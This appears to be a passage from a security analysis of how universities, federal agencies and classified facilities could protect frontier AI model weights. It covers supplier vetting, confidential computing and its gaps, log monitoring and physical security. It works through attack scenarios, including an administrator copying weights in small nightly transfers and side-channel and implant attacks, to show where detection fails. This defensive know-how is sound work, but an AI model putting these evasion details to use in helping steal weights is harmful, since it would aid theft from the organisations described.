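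The SL5 draft is less specific than this about suppliers. For most of its supply chain controls, Thiergart and colleagues refer to NIST's SP 800-161, though they suggest X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests for critical components. They also want organizations to test the security features on a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery.

Testing a random sample of accelerators is a good way to find widespread faults but is likely to miss a targeted swap. If someone has altered 50 of 1,000 accelerators, a random sample of 50 has about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is altered, the chance falls to 5%. Even if the sample includes an altered chip, the test has to be able to detect the change, and a chip with a hidden function could pass every test of its advertised features.

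### How the three kinds of site buy hardware

A university usually buys a supercomputer through a competitive tender, in which price and performance weigh heavily and security counts only if the tender includes security terms. Many centers also buy a support contract under which vendor engineers connect remotely. The edition of SP 800-171 required by defense contracts has no supply chain section but covers maintenance. It requires a center to use multifactor authentication for remote repairs, supervise engineers who lack the necessary authorization, and erase protected data from equipment before sending it out for repair.

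Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, and bars universities from spending federal grants on it. The ban may keep a suspect camera or router out of a computing center, but it does not help the center judge the accelerator it wants to buy.

A FISMA-moderate system must do more. Under SR-6, the agency reviews its suppliers at intervals it sets, and NIST suggests considering foreign ownership and how well a supplier checks its own subcontractors. SR-10 requires inspections for tampering, and NIST lists new packaging or a different factory location as possible reasons to inspect. SR-11 requires a policy against counterfeit parts and a report when one is found. But the agency decides which components to inspect and could leave out the accelerators.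 SR-9, which requires protection against tampering, applies only at the high baseline.

Classified buyers have options the others lack. SR-6 reviews can draw on intelligence about suppliers, and an agency that runs classified systems can get far more of it than a university can. The Defense Department can also exclude a company from contracts for national security systems because of supply chain risk. Its Trusted Foundry program accredits chip manufacturers for government work. Thiergart and colleagues think the program could supply some components for an SL5 site, but private companies can use it only if they are working for the government.

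These options don't normally extend to the accelerator. Venado, the Los Alamos machine that runs OpenAI's o3, uses NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips. The University of Texas uses the same commercial chips in Vista, a supercomputer for open academic research. The government can vet the integrator, guard the shipment and control repairs more strictly than a university can, but it cannot use a trusted foundry to secure a chip that another factory has already made. The three kinds of site therefore differ most in how they handle the hardware after manufacture.

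University, government and classified sites could probably all meet the SL3 sourcing requirement by choosing established suppliers and checking them properly. At SL4, the accelerator is a problem for all three, because none can audit a commercial chip's code unless the manufacturer cooperates.

### How confidential computing protects weights in use

Confidential computing, which is available on current NVIDIA systems, is meant to protect the weights while a model runs, when ordinary encryption no longer does. It creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's administrators are not supposed to be able to read.

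1. During manufacture, the chipmaker gives each accelerator a secret key that serves as its identity. This key and the circuits that guard it are the root of trust, on which every later check depends.
2. The host processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a protected area of its own memory that the host's operating system cannot read. Intel's version is called TDX. The accelerator starts in confidential mode at the same time.
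3. Both chips measure the software they have loaded by computing a digital fingerprint of it, and sign the result. The signed statement is called an attestation. The owner of the weights compares the fingerprints with those of approved software and checks that the signatures trace back to Intel and NVIDIA.
4. If everything matches, the owner releases the key that decrypts the weights. The software decrypts them inside the virtual machine and encrypts them again for the trip to the accelerator.
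5. The accelerator blocks the host from the part of its memory where the model runs. If the model needs several accelerators, the links between them are encrypted as well.

Confidential computing could greatly reduce the number of people at a research site who can read the weights. In the earlier example of a shared center, 19 administrators, support staff and vendor engineers could copy one group's weights. With it, they would find only an encrypted file on the storage system and, on the computing nodes, an area of memory they could not read. An AI company could keep the decryption key and release it for each approved job, so the center's staff would never hold readable weights.

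Confidential computing does not protect the weights from researchers whose own code runs inside the protected area, because that code can read whatever the model can. At SL4, RAND therefore requires that only audited, signed code run there and that it output only the model's response. The environment must also generate the encryption key for the weights and never release it. Interpretability research fits these conditions poorly because researchers want to see the model's internal signals as well as its answers.

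Attestation is also harder on an isolated network, because the AI company that owns the weights could not check a machine with no external connection from outside. The site would have to run its own checking service with copies of the manufacturers' certificates, and bring in an update whenever a manufacturer withdraws a certificate. The AI company would have to trust that service and the people who run it.

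### What it costs to switch on

In mid-2024, RAND described confidential computing on graphics processors as nascent and not ready for production. Two performance studies from 2026 suggest that speed is no longer a strong objection, at least on a single server. Both studies used NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of accelerators, and both come from companies in the confidential computing business, which have an interest in reporting small slowdowns.

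*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with confidential computing on and off. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) made similar comparisons on a newer GPU, the B300, but most of its figures are from single runs.

| Task | Loss of speed | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model, well-configured software | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
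| Running a model, standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running a model, various configurations | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Arithmetic within the accelerator | About 0.2% | Yin and Wang |
| Moving data between host and accelerator | About 80% | Yin and Wang |

The last two rows explain much of the variation in the others. Under confidential computing, the accelerator computes at almost full speed, but all data moving between it and the host must go through a slow, encrypted channel. Standard AI software constantly makes small transfers over this channel and is designed to overlap them, but here they have to run one at a time. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one common workload by changing a single setting. They also cut the loading time for a large model from 287 seconds to 8.4.

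Interpretability research depends on this slow channel more than a chat service does, because researchers often copy a model's internal signals to the host for analysis. At Yin and Wang's measured speeds, a 2-gigabyte record of these signals would take about 0.17 seconds to copy instead of 0.03. Most researchers could accept that delay. Thousands of small copies would add relatively more delay, because each has a fixed setup time.

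These tests used single servers, so they don't cover some problems that arise on a supercomputer. Large jobs run on many nodes, and neither study measured the traffic between nodes. Most research clusters also run jobs directly on each node's operating system, so a center would have to introduce confidential virtual machines first. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode turns off some of NVIDIA's performance-measuring tools so that they cannot leak protected data, which would make it harder for researchers to tune their own code. Confidential computing would probably be easier to use on a few dedicated servers than on the whole cluster.

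### Gaps in current accelerators

The limits of the protection are a bigger obstacle to SL5 than slow transfers. Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator to keep the weights safe even if an attacker controls the host, intercepts the links between chips or physically attacks the hardware. In March 2026 they judged that commercial products did not yet fully meet this standard.

One gap is that Blackwell relies on the protected area in the host processor to isolate its memory and check code, so a flaw in Intel's technology, for example, could expose a model running on an NVIDIA accelerator. The SL5 draft would have the accelerator control its own memory. The accelerator would block the host's access before decrypting any data and encrypt the results before restoring access.

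Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their confidential computing is meant to stop. In 2024, RAND noted the same omission in NVIDIA's previous generation of accelerators. RAND lists ways to attack secure hardware, including freezing memory chips to recover the keys left in them, disturbing a chip's clock or voltage so that it skips instructions, and firing a laser at a transistor. RAND thinks that probably only large organizations have the expertise, and that these include skilled state attackers.

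This omission matters most at a site whose operator the AI company does not fully trust. Confidential computing is supposed to let a company run its model on someone else's machine, but the operator of that machine can physically open it. A university that relied on the technology would still need to control who can reach the servers. At a classified facility, guards and escorts already make a physical attack difficult, so the gap is less serious there.

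Asad and Grunseid write that the technology keeps weights encrypted even in the accelerator's memory and protects them from someone with physical access. But Yin and Wang write that data in this memory are protected by access controls and are not encrypted, citing a study of the system's security, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). Asad and Grunseid measured only performance and state that they did not test whether the protection works, so a site should assume that the memory is not encrypted.

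Gu and colleagues also found the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so they had to reconstruct how it works. They reported several security findings to NVIDIA. Their reconstruction falls far short of the source-code audit that RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for. Attestation cannot replace that audit, because it shows that a chip is running the approved firmware but not whether that firmware has flaws.

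Yin and Wang identify a further weakness in B300 servers shared by several customers. Fabric Manager, software that runs on the host, sets up the network connecting the accelerators. Attestation lets a customer verify the confidential virtual machine and the accelerators, but it does not yet cover Fabric Manager or the routes it programs. A research center could reduce the problem by giving a whole server to one project.

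The last gap concerns code that has already passed inspection. An attacker who controls the host may be able to run approved operations in a harmful order, so that together they leak data that none of them would leak alone. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current products have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest two approaches:

- The accelerator's firmware could allow only approved sequences of operations. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this and also removes the need to trust the host processor.
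- A site could merge many operations into one larger program and verify that it leaks nothing. This doesn't require the manufacturer's help, but it could be more work for the site.

Both approaches are easier for a service that repeats the same task than for researchers who keep inventing new tasks. Thiergart and colleagues do not yet know whether such methods are feasible for some workloads, including interpretability.

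### What the shared hardware means for SL5

All three kinds of site buy commercial accelerators, so none can reach SL5 simply by choosing a better product. A classified facility can partly make up for this, because a hidden function in a chip is less useful to a thief if the network has no outside connection, and a physical attack is harder in a guarded room where nobody works alone. These measures may block enough of the remaining attacks for the facility to reach a higher level than its accelerators alone would indicate. However, they would not reveal a backdoor that an OC5 attacker had planted at the factory, and the attacker might also recruit an insider to help use it.

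RAND's proposed sealed device for SL5 would need a tamperproof enclosure. RAND asks for "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a federal standard with only four levels, and adds that compliance may not be enough without advice from national security agencies.

Buying from several suppliers would reduce the chance that one compromised company exposes everything. The SL5 draft recommends this where feasible, but Thiergart and colleagues accept that the market may not offer enough choice. Research groups might also have to rewrite and retune their software for a second brand of accelerator.

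The more direct solution is to get manufacturers to add the missing features, which Thiergart and colleagues expect to take years. Buyers have to request them while engineers are still planning the chip, because most cannot be added later. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for their 2028 or 2029 target. A single university has little influence over a chipmaker's plans, so it would depend on AI companies or the government to ask for these features.

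## Monitoring and detection

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so staff won't find any weights missing after a theft. They can learn of it only from records of what people and programs did. If an analyst spots an unauthorized copy while it is still on the machine, the site can delete it. Once the copy has left, the records can only help staff explain the loss.

### What a supercomputer can record

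A theft of weights can leave traces in seven kinds of activity, which a supercomputer records in different places and at different cost.

| Activity | Where to record it | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | Login nodes and the servers that check passwords | Cheap, but a stolen account looks normal |
| Privileged commands | Every node where administrators work | Cheap, but an administrator may be able to turn off the recording |
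| File reads | Storage servers, or the nodes that use them | Very large volume; can slow the file system |
| New copies | Storage servers, or searches of the whole file system | Searches of petabytes are slow |
| Job contents | Scheduler logs in the management zone | Show who ran a job and where, but little of what the code did |
| Traffic between nodes | The fast internal network | Direct memory transfers bypass the operating system |
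| Data leaving the site | Transfer nodes and the outside connection | Fast flows overwhelm ordinary monitoring tools |

Privileged commands are a good place to start monitoring because there are relatively few of them. *Top HPC Players Creating New Security Architecture Amid Neglect* (Shah, 2023) reports that MIT stopped giving its supercomputer administrators direct root access, or full control of a machine. They now use sudo, a command that grants the same powers and records how they use them. However, if administrators may use sudo to open a full root session, the log may show only that the session began.

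Logging every file read could produce more data than a large monitoring center handles. OmniSOC, a security monitoring center at Indiana University that other institutions pay to share, processes more than 16 terabytes of logs and 17.2 billion events a day, or roughly 930 bytes per event. If a file system delivered 1 terabyte a second in 1-megabyte reads, and each read generated a 930-byte record, it would produce a million records a second and about 80 terabytes of logs a day, five times what OmniSOC handles for all its members. Recording only the opening of each file would reduce the volume but would not show how much of the file someone read. A better compromise would be to record every read of the weight files and only the opening of other files.

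The scheduler's logs provide a basic record of job contents. SP 800-223 describes how some centers add to this record by placing scripts around the commands that compile programs and submit jobs. The scripts collect information about software libraries and patterns of reading and writing. Centers mainly use this information to understand how people use the machine, but it could also show that a job described as a climate simulation had read a model's weights.

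In the draft of SP 800-234, NIST's supercomputer overlay, Guo and colleagues advise centers to log the management zone in most detail, then the access zone, and to give the storage and computing zones the lowest priority. This order makes sense for protecting the machine, since whoever controls the management zone controls much of the rest. But the weights are in the storage and computing zones, so a center that followed the order without adjusting it could keep poor records of what users read, even if it recorded their logins very well.

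Parallel computing adds to the volume of logs because many nodes may each record the same event. The draft suggests removing duplicates and, where the risk is tolerable, recording fewer kinds of event. It warns that cutting logs of privileged actions may be riskier than summarizing or discarding other logs. It also warns that log volumes can grow quickly and unexpectedly, and that an overflowing log system can cause further failures. Nodes without disks are especially vulnerable because they have nowhere to keep their records if the central log service fails.

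### Why theft is hard to detect on these machines

Ordinary monitoring software tracks operating system activity, so it may miss direct memory transfers over a supercomputer's fast internal networks. Guo and colleagues add that the speed, novelty and complexity of these networks make suspicious activity hard to detect.

Traffic that leaves the machine is easier to observe, but its volume is large. The draft overlay suggests that a center duplicate the data flow and inspect the copy, so that the original still moves at full speed. This inspection cannot stop a transfer unless a person or program reacts within the few minutes that a fast transfer takes. If the thief has encrypted the data, analysts can see only its size, timing and destination.

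Compute nodes usually have few security agents, the small programs that report suspicious activity on a computer. Vendors write most agents for laptops and office servers, and some don't work on nodes that use remote storage. Agents also take processor time from research, and a delay on one node can hold up a job running on thousands. *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024) lists monitoring every node among the controls that are inapplicable or unreasonable. According to Shah, an engineer from Amazon's cloud business told a 2022 workshop that people often treat a supercomputer as a walled garden, where everything behind the entrance "gets to be the Wild West."

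Research workloads are also irregular. A group may use the machine lightly for months, then run new code on hundreds of nodes the week before a deadline and send the results abroad at 3 a.m. Anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behavior, works poorly where normal behavior varies this much. At OmniSOC's volume, a detection rule that wrongly flagged one event in a million would raise 17,200 false alerts a day.

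Supercomputers do have some advantages. Their nodes are largely identical, and systems in the management zone regularly check each one against a central configuration. On a diskless machine, staff can scan one copy of the system image for vulnerabilities instead of thousands of nodes. Separate networks for management and computing traffic also make unusual connections easier to see. For example, there are few legitimate reasons for a computer in the computing zone to try to reach the management network.

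### From access logs to logs that nobody can edit

RAND's benchmarks start with a record of who accessed the weights and gradually require more people to examine more of the activity around them.

| Level | What the site records or checks | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Which account accessed the weights, and when | Can be one person |
| SL2 | All sensitive interactions, in logs that nobody can edit; copies of the weights | A qualified team on call at all hours |
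| SL3 | Manual review of samples, anomaly detection, frequent compromise assessment, comparison with a known-good configuration, honeypots | At least 24 people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger |
| SL4 | Alerts on any communication outside a small set of known behaviors; logs protected in hardware; a 24-hour review period for changes to the weight interface | About 100 people |

At SL2, sensitive interactions include direct access to the weights, use of any code that can reach them, and changes to security settings. The other SL2 requirement, keeping track of copies, is harder on a shared file system. A search by file name would miss a renamed copy. Hashing, which computes a short fingerprint of a file's contents, would find it, but would miss a copy that someone had compressed or split.

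SL3 requires people to read some of the records, chosen at random or by a method that favors suspicious cases. Automated tools check for changes such as increases in data volume, connection length and the number of connections. A compromise assessment looks for evidence that an intruder is already inside. Staff also frequently compare the running software with a "gold image," a read-only copy of the known-good configuration of all software that matters to the weights' security.

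Supercomputer centers are well placed to make this comparison because they already manage their nodes centrally. But the draft overlay limits integrity checks to system software and excludes programs that users install, which are the most likely to handle the weights on a research machine.

A honeypot is bait that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, such as a fake weight file on a poorly protected server. If anyone opens it, the security team gets an alert. RAND notes that honeypots are controversial and many experts consider them ineffective. On a shared supercomputer, backup software that reads every file would set off alerts unless staff excluded it. A storage administrator might also know which files are real, so the bait would work better against outsiders.

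At SL4, a site must match every communication to one of a small number of well-understood uses and investigate any that don't match, whereas anomaly detection usually looks for suspicious behavior. The site must also protect its logs with hardware, for example by sending them to a separate, isolated network through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Even an administrator with full control of the supercomputer could not then delete them. RAND adds no further monitoring measures at SL5.

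### Who watches the logs

A university center rarely has enough staff to monitor around the clock. OmniSOC estimates that a university would need four security engineers to do so, at about $572,000 a year in salaries, taxes and benefits. Four people working 40 hours each cover 160 of the 168 hours in a week, with no cover for holidays or illness. Nebraska's chief information security officer told EdTech Magazine (2020) that his university would need five to seven more full-time staff to match what OmniSOC provided.

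OmniSOC charges a member that sends it 50 to 200 gigabytes of logs a day roughly $81,000 to $98,000 a year for its core service. Its members include Purdue, Rutgers, Virginia Tech and ACCESS, a National Science Foundation program that gives researchers time on supercomputers across the country. ACCESS's membership does not mean that OmniSOC monitors every machine in the program. ResearchSOC, a similar service for research facilities, appears to have merged into OmniSOC, since its old web address now shows OmniSOC's page *Large Colleges and Universities*.

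According to OmniSOC's *Core services*, first-line analysts watch alerts at all hours, but deeper analysis and threat hunting usually take place during business hours, with second-line analysts on call at night. OmniSOC also gets threat intelligence, or information about attackers and their methods, from its members, law enforcement and REN-ISAC, a network through which universities share security information. Campus Technology's *Universities Launch Joint Cyber Security Operations Center* (2018) adds that OmniSOC combines campus data with governmental and corporate security subscriptions. None of these descriptions mentions classified intelligence.

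| | University HPC center | FISMA-moderate system | Classified facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log coverage | Set locally; SP 800-171 adds requirements for regulated systems | Logging controls in the moderate baseline, with details that the agency sets | Controls from the same catalog, plus monitoring of individual users |
| Retention | Set locally; 30 days is standard at OmniSOC | Set by the agency under federal logging policy | Set by the rules for the particular system; rarely public |
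| Staffed hours | All hours for first-line analysts at OmniSOC members | No fixed hours in the baseline | Rarely public |
| Threat intelligence | REN-ISAC, other universities, law enforcement, vendors | Government alerts; classified reports where the agency has cleared analysts | Classified reports through the responsible agency |

A university center that doesn't handle regulated data may have no obligation to do any of this monitoring. Guo notes that supercomputers funded by the National Science Foundation have no formal compliance requirement, while US government supercomputers need authorization and audits. Some universities do more than they have to. Shah reports that new users of MIT's campus system start with about two nodes, and staff watch their activity before giving them more. This gives staff some idea of each user's normal behavior before the user can do much damage.

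Federal agencies use the term "continuous monitoring" for control CA-7 in the NIST catalog, which requires an organization to keep checking whether its controls still work. An organization can do this without anyone watching the logs overnight. SI-4 covers watching for intruders and AU-6 covers reviewing logs, and both are in the moderate baseline. A 2021 Office of Management and Budget memorandum, which the draft overlay cites, required agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cold storage. The Defense Department's supercomputing program has a security center for each of its five supercomputing centers, according to Shah.

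Classified facilities add the user activity monitoring that national insider threat policy requires. The minimum required capabilities include recording keystrokes, capturing screens and tracking documents when someone renames or moves them. These tools suit the workstations where people read and write documents, but there is little public information on how well they work on a supercomputer's nodes.

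Access to classified intelligence helps most against known attackers. A site with this access might learn, before commercial security firms do, the address of a server that a foreign intelligence service uses. The access helps much less in identifying an employee who has never contacted that service and is copying files with ordinary commands.

The security team that RAND describes is a larger obstacle for universities. MIT had 11 engineers for three supercomputer clusters, fewer than half of the 24 security staff at SL3, and the engineers' main job was to run the machines. At SL2, RAND requires a team on call that may be internal or external, so a shared service could meet the requirement. At SL3, the team needs at least one person with hands-on experience of state-level attackers, and enough time to learn how people use one particular model.

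### An administrator who copies the weights at night

Suppose a storage administrator tries to steal a 2-terabyte model by copying 20 gigabytes a night over eight hours. The whole file would take 100 nights, a version cut to 4 bits per weight would take 25, and the smallest useful part, a tenth of the full size, would take 10. The transfer would run at about 5.6 megabits a second, or 1/18,000 of the capacity of a 100-gigabit connection. The administrator is authorized to use the system and often works at night, when maintenance disturbs fewer people.

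At a university center, the login servers would record each session, and the sudo log would probably show the commands. The storage system might record the file being opened. The people most likely to read these records are the administrator's colleagues, or even the administrator. Logs from the whole machine usually go to servers in the management zone. An account with full rights there might be able to change them, but copies forwarded to an outside monitoring service would survive.

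OmniSOC requires its members to send records of traffic entering and leaving their networks, intrusion alerts, name lookups and reports from critical computers. Login records, logs from individual services and records of traffic inside the network are optional. If an administrator sent a small part of a weight file to the same outside address every night, OmniSOC's analysts would therefore see the connections, but they might not know that the administrator had opened the file just before each one. OmniSOC does look for regular connections, because malware often contacts its controller on a schedule, but a transfer to a cloud storage service popular with researchers would look like an automatic backup.

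Log retention is also a problem. With the standard 30 days of logs, an analyst who became suspicious on the hundredth night would find no record of the first 70. The analyst could show that 600 gigabytes had left, but not that the thief had a complete copy.

A FISMA-moderate system should keep better evidence of a theft. Its baseline requires the agency to log privileged actions (AC-6(9)), monitor outbound traffic (SI-4(4)) and compare records from different parts of the organization (AU-6(3)). AU-9(4) allows only some privileged users to manage the logs, so the agency can exclude its storage administrators from that group. With a year of records in active storage, an investigator could probably reconstruct the whole theft.

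Timely detection is less certain, because the agency decides how often to review the logs and what to look for. NIST includes AC-2(12), its control for detecting unusual account use, only in the high baseline. A reviewer who checked only for failed logins and unknown programs would miss unusual account use that involved neither.

At a classified facility, the administrator could not send the file to an outside address. The copying inside the supercomputer might be just as hard to notice, but the administrator would have to move the weights onto a removable drive or another approved medium. User activity monitoring could record that transfer, and the insider threat team could compare it with work schedules and travel reports. The classified site is therefore the most likely of the three to stop the theft, mainly because its isolation forces the administrator to do something unusual that people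 are watching for.

All three kinds of site could improve detection, as long as they record file reads, by adding up how much of the weight file each account has read over several months instead of judging each night separately. RAND asks for similar totals at SL3 for queries to a model, so that a user cannot hide an attack in many small sessions. In this case, the administrator would reach 200 gigabytes on the tenth night. However, storage administrators have ordinary reasons to read large files, such as moving data to new disks, so the site needs someone who can tell whether that work was scheduled.

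### Whether a dedicated machine is easier to monitor

Most of these difficulties come from sharing a machine, so a site could keep the weights on a dedicated one. If only one approved program needs to read the weight file, a read by anything else is suspicious, and the night copy could trigger an alert on the first evening. RAND makes a similar argument at SL4, where sensitive devices run far less software, so monitoring is less noisy.

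A shared computing center could produce far more false alerts than a dedicated machine. If a shared center makes 2,000 outbound transfers a day and a detection rule wrongly flags 1% of them, its staff would have 20 false alerts to investigate every day. With the same rule, a dedicated machine that makes 20 transfers a day would produce one false alert every five days on average, and a small team could investigate each one properly.

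This advantage depends on the machine's work being predictable. Answering users' questions with a finished model is highly repetitive, but interpretability research isn't, because each experiment may read the weights in a new way. The SL5 draft's rule that only signed programs may run near the weights would help, since staff would know in advance what each program should read and how much it should send out. The rule would slow the research but give staff a clear standard of normal behavior to monitor against.

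Administrators would still do irregular work on a dedicated machine, such as replacing disks, testing updates and fixing failures at odd hours. Approved maintenance tools can also copy files. The site could require a work order for each maintenance session and have someone outside the storage team compare it with the log. This is easier with a few sessions a week than with hundreds.

A dedicated machine still needs the same round-the-clock monitoring as a large center, and one small project would have to pay for it. Sharing a monitoring service would spread the cost, but the logs would have to leave the isolated network, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights in them. If the site counted the logs toward its SL4 limit of about 25 kilobits a second, it could send only three or four records of OmniSOC's average size each second. It would have to summarize the logs first, so outside analysts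 would see only the summaries. The site could instead keep the full logs on a separate isolated network and employ analysts on site, which classified facilities are better staffed to do than universities.

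## Physical security

Someone with physical access to the servers can avoid most network controls and monitoring by removing a drive, and a single drive can hold a 2-terabyte model. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key, but RAND notes that an intruder can also attach a small device and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data. In 2024, a USB stick that types its own commands cost about $80, and a cable containing a remotely controlled chip cost about $180.

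Burglary carries more risk of arrest than hacking, but a foreign state can reduce its own risk by anonymously hiring local criminals. Almost 12% of more than 20,000 US data breaches on public record involved a physical element, although RAND warns that its source may define "physical element" differently. Intruders at a data facility in Chicago overpowered the guard and stole servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, thieves posed as night cleaners and attached devices that recorded what staff typed.

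### From the site boundary to the cable

A university campus is usually open to the public. The machine room often shares a building with offices or classrooms, and cleaners and electricians may have keys to it. Some universities share a separate data center, as Harvard, MIT, Boston University and others do in Holyoke, Massachusetts. Others rent space in a colocation building, where the landlord manages the doors and guards and each tenant has its own cage or cabinets. Many centers also give tours, which bring strangers close to the machines.

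The table follows a visitor inward at each kind of site. The university column describes common practice, since no general rule applies.

| Layer | University HPC center | FISMA-moderate system | Classified facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site boundary | Open campus | No fence required | Often a fence and a guarded gate |
| Building | Shared with other users | Checks at entry points and visitor records (PE-3, PE-8) | Controlled entry, with escorts for uncleared visitors |
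| Machine room | Card reader, often cameras | Alarms and surveillance equipment (PE-6(1)) | Solid walls, floor and ceiling; intrusion alarms |
| Cage or cabinet | Locks vary | No separate authorization required | Approved safes, or a room secure enough for open storage |
| Cable | Ordinary trays and ducts | Controlled access to lines (PE-4) | Hardened or alarmed conduit for sensitive lines |

If the university handles controlled unclassified information, SP 800-171 adds six physical requirements, including escorts for visitors, logs of who enters and control of keys. These requirements apply only to the parts of the center that handle this information.

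The moderate baseline protects the building better than the racks inside it. An agency must control its entrances, but it decides where guards are necessary, and a badge reader may be enough. Only the high baseline requires a separate authorization for physical access to the system itself (PE-3(1)). Under the moderate baseline, an employee with a badge for the machine room could therefore have access to every cabinet in it.

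Secure rooms called SCIFs are mandatory for sensitive compartmented information but not necessarily for other secret or top secret information, according to a description on EverySpec, an online library of government specifications. Venado's move to a classified network therefore does not establish that OpenAI's model is in a SCIF.

### From guarded doors to weekly inspections

RAND's physical measures start with keeping strangers out and end with close supervision of the people allowed in.

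| Level | Doors and guards | Searches | Devices and leaked signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Guarded data center; restricted and logged visits | None | None |
| SL3 | Two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space | For intruders, for example hourly; for unauthorized devices, for example monthly | None beyond the searches |
| SL4 | People and electronic systems guard every route, so that no one or two people can enter without further approval | As at SL3 | No phones, laptops or USB sticks near the equipment; a separate room, out of sight of windows and away from thin shared walls |
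| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times; nobody uses the system alone | Inspection of every device on the isolated network, for example weekly | Protection equivalent to that for TS/SCI |

A standard commercial cloud provider meets the SL2 requirement, so a company can get this protection by renting servers. A university machine room with good locks but no guard does not meet the requirement as written.

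At SL3, both entrances on each path must be locked or staffed at all times. A building door that the university locks only at night does not count during the day, which may leave the machine room door as the only barrier. An extra locked door in the corridor could solve this cheaply. RAND also wants physical security run by the organization itself or a high-end security company, not the building's owner, so an organization in a colocation building could not rely on its landlord.

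The searches at SL3 limit how long a hidden device can operate. A device planted at a random time would work for an average of about 15 days before a monthly sweep, or three to four days before a weekly one. At SL5, inspectors also look for drill holes and replaced cables, because a good implant may look like an ordinary part.

SL4 combines guards with electronic systems partly because either can fail. Researchers have copied hotel master keys by exploiting a flaw in one manufacturer's digital locks, and activists gained access to hundreds of thousands of security cameras made by Verkada. SL4 also bars untrusted equipment from the room that holds the weights, which rules out a cage in a shared hall.

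The ban on phones protects against their owners' carelessness as well as deliberate theft. In a 2023 experiment that RAND cites, researchers recorded typing with a phone's microphone and identified passwords from the sound with high probability. An employee with malware on a personal phone could therefore unknowingly reveal a password.

### How to build a SCIF

*Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), issued under ICD 705 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets detailed construction rules for SCIFs. It treats the floor and ceiling as part of the perimeter, along with the walls, doors and windows. Builders must join the walls permanently to the true floor and ceiling, and may not anchor them to a raised floor or false ceiling. Many machine rooms have raised floors for cables and cooling air, so an intruder could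 crawl under a wall that stopped at the raised floor. The perimeter must also be built so that a break-in leaves visible damage, even in these hidden spaces.

Automated entry systems must combine at least two methods, such as a badge and a PIN. They may control entry while people are working in the room, but cannot be used to secure the door when the room is empty. An alarm system must detect anyone who enters or tries to enter.

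An accrediting official can take a room's surroundings into account under a principle called security in depth. Outer layers such as fences and guarded buildings make staff more likely to detect intruders before they reach the room. Within the United States, ODNI allows lighter construction and slower alarm response where such layers exist. A room on a guarded laboratory site may therefore be built more lightly than the same room on an open campus.

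Spies can exploit the construction of a secure facility. ODNI allows only US companies to design and build SCIFs, generally using US citizens, permanent residents or others with protected status, and bans putting unencrypted plans on the internet. Cleared staff must escort any uncleared workers who enter a SCIF that is already operating. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) advises agreeing on security plans with the accrediting official before anyone designs the room, orders materials or signs contracts. It also warns that makers of prefabricated rooms may wrongly claim that their products qualify without modification. A university that wanted to save time with a modular data center would have to check such claims.

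### Red and black zones in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues adapt these rules for AI companies. Any system with network access to protected information must be in a red zone, a hardened area built to ICD 705 standards. A black zone has no network path to that information. Both can be in the same building, so a site could keep its reception, ordinary offices and public website in a black zone.

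Every entrance and exit of a red zone has a vestibule with two interlocking doors, multifactor authentication and sensors that detect a second person. Someone who follows an employee through the first door cannot simply walk through the next. The draft bans all wireless equipment, and bans windows unless a safety code requires them. Walls must block the sound of conversation.

The zones include researchers' desks as well as servers, because the draft covers every place from which someone can reach the SL5 network. Only custodians with the highest sensitivity level may enter a red zone without an escort. Read literally, the draft would require a company to vet all its researchers as custodians or escort them throughout the working day. A later version may need a separate category for rooms with terminals but no weights.

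Even encrypted traffic from a weight enclave needs physical protection wherever it leaves a red zone. The site must run the cable through hardened conduit or a carrier with an alarm, which is practical between neighboring buildings but not across a country.

The draft follows the SCIF rules on alarms, which require guards to respond within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, and within 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers when they leave. A running server cannot go into a safe, so a machine room is closer to open storage and the five-minute limit suits it better.

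Whether five minutes is fast enough depends on how long the building can hold up an intruder after the first alarm:

delay after the alarm > response time

Suppose an intruder sets off a sensor at the building door and then needs seven minutes to get through the vestibule and a locked rack. Guards who take five minutes arrive in time, but guards who take 15 do not. A university could help its guards arrive in time by moving its first sensor farther out, adding barriers or stationing guards closer. These measures would not stop an employee whose badge opens the door without setting off an alarm.

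### Why experts disagree about leaked signals

Electronic equipment gives off radio waves, sound and heat, and its power use changes with the work it does. An attacker who measures these effects is using a side channel. The CIA once picked up the sounds of an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones in an office below the embassy. More recently, researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000.

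Side channels were among the attacks on which RAND's experts disagreed most, perhaps because some were thinking of stealing the weights themselves and others of stealing the key that decrypts them. Many consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way because the signal carries so little data. At an assumed 100 bits a second, a 2-terabyte file would take about 5,000 years and the 200 gigabytes that RAND's advice treats as the useful size would take about 500, while a 256-bit decryption key would take less than three seconds.

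The evidence is also hard to weigh because the organizations with the most experience of these attacks rarely publish results. Governments have worked on them since World War II, but the first unclassified paper appeared only in 1985. RAND considers AI accelerators relatively vulnerable because they are new, and expects more specialized attacks on them. But a laboratory demonstration on a single computer may be weak evidence of the risk to a data center, where a spy outside a hall with thousands of busy processors would have to separate one faint signal from many similar ones.

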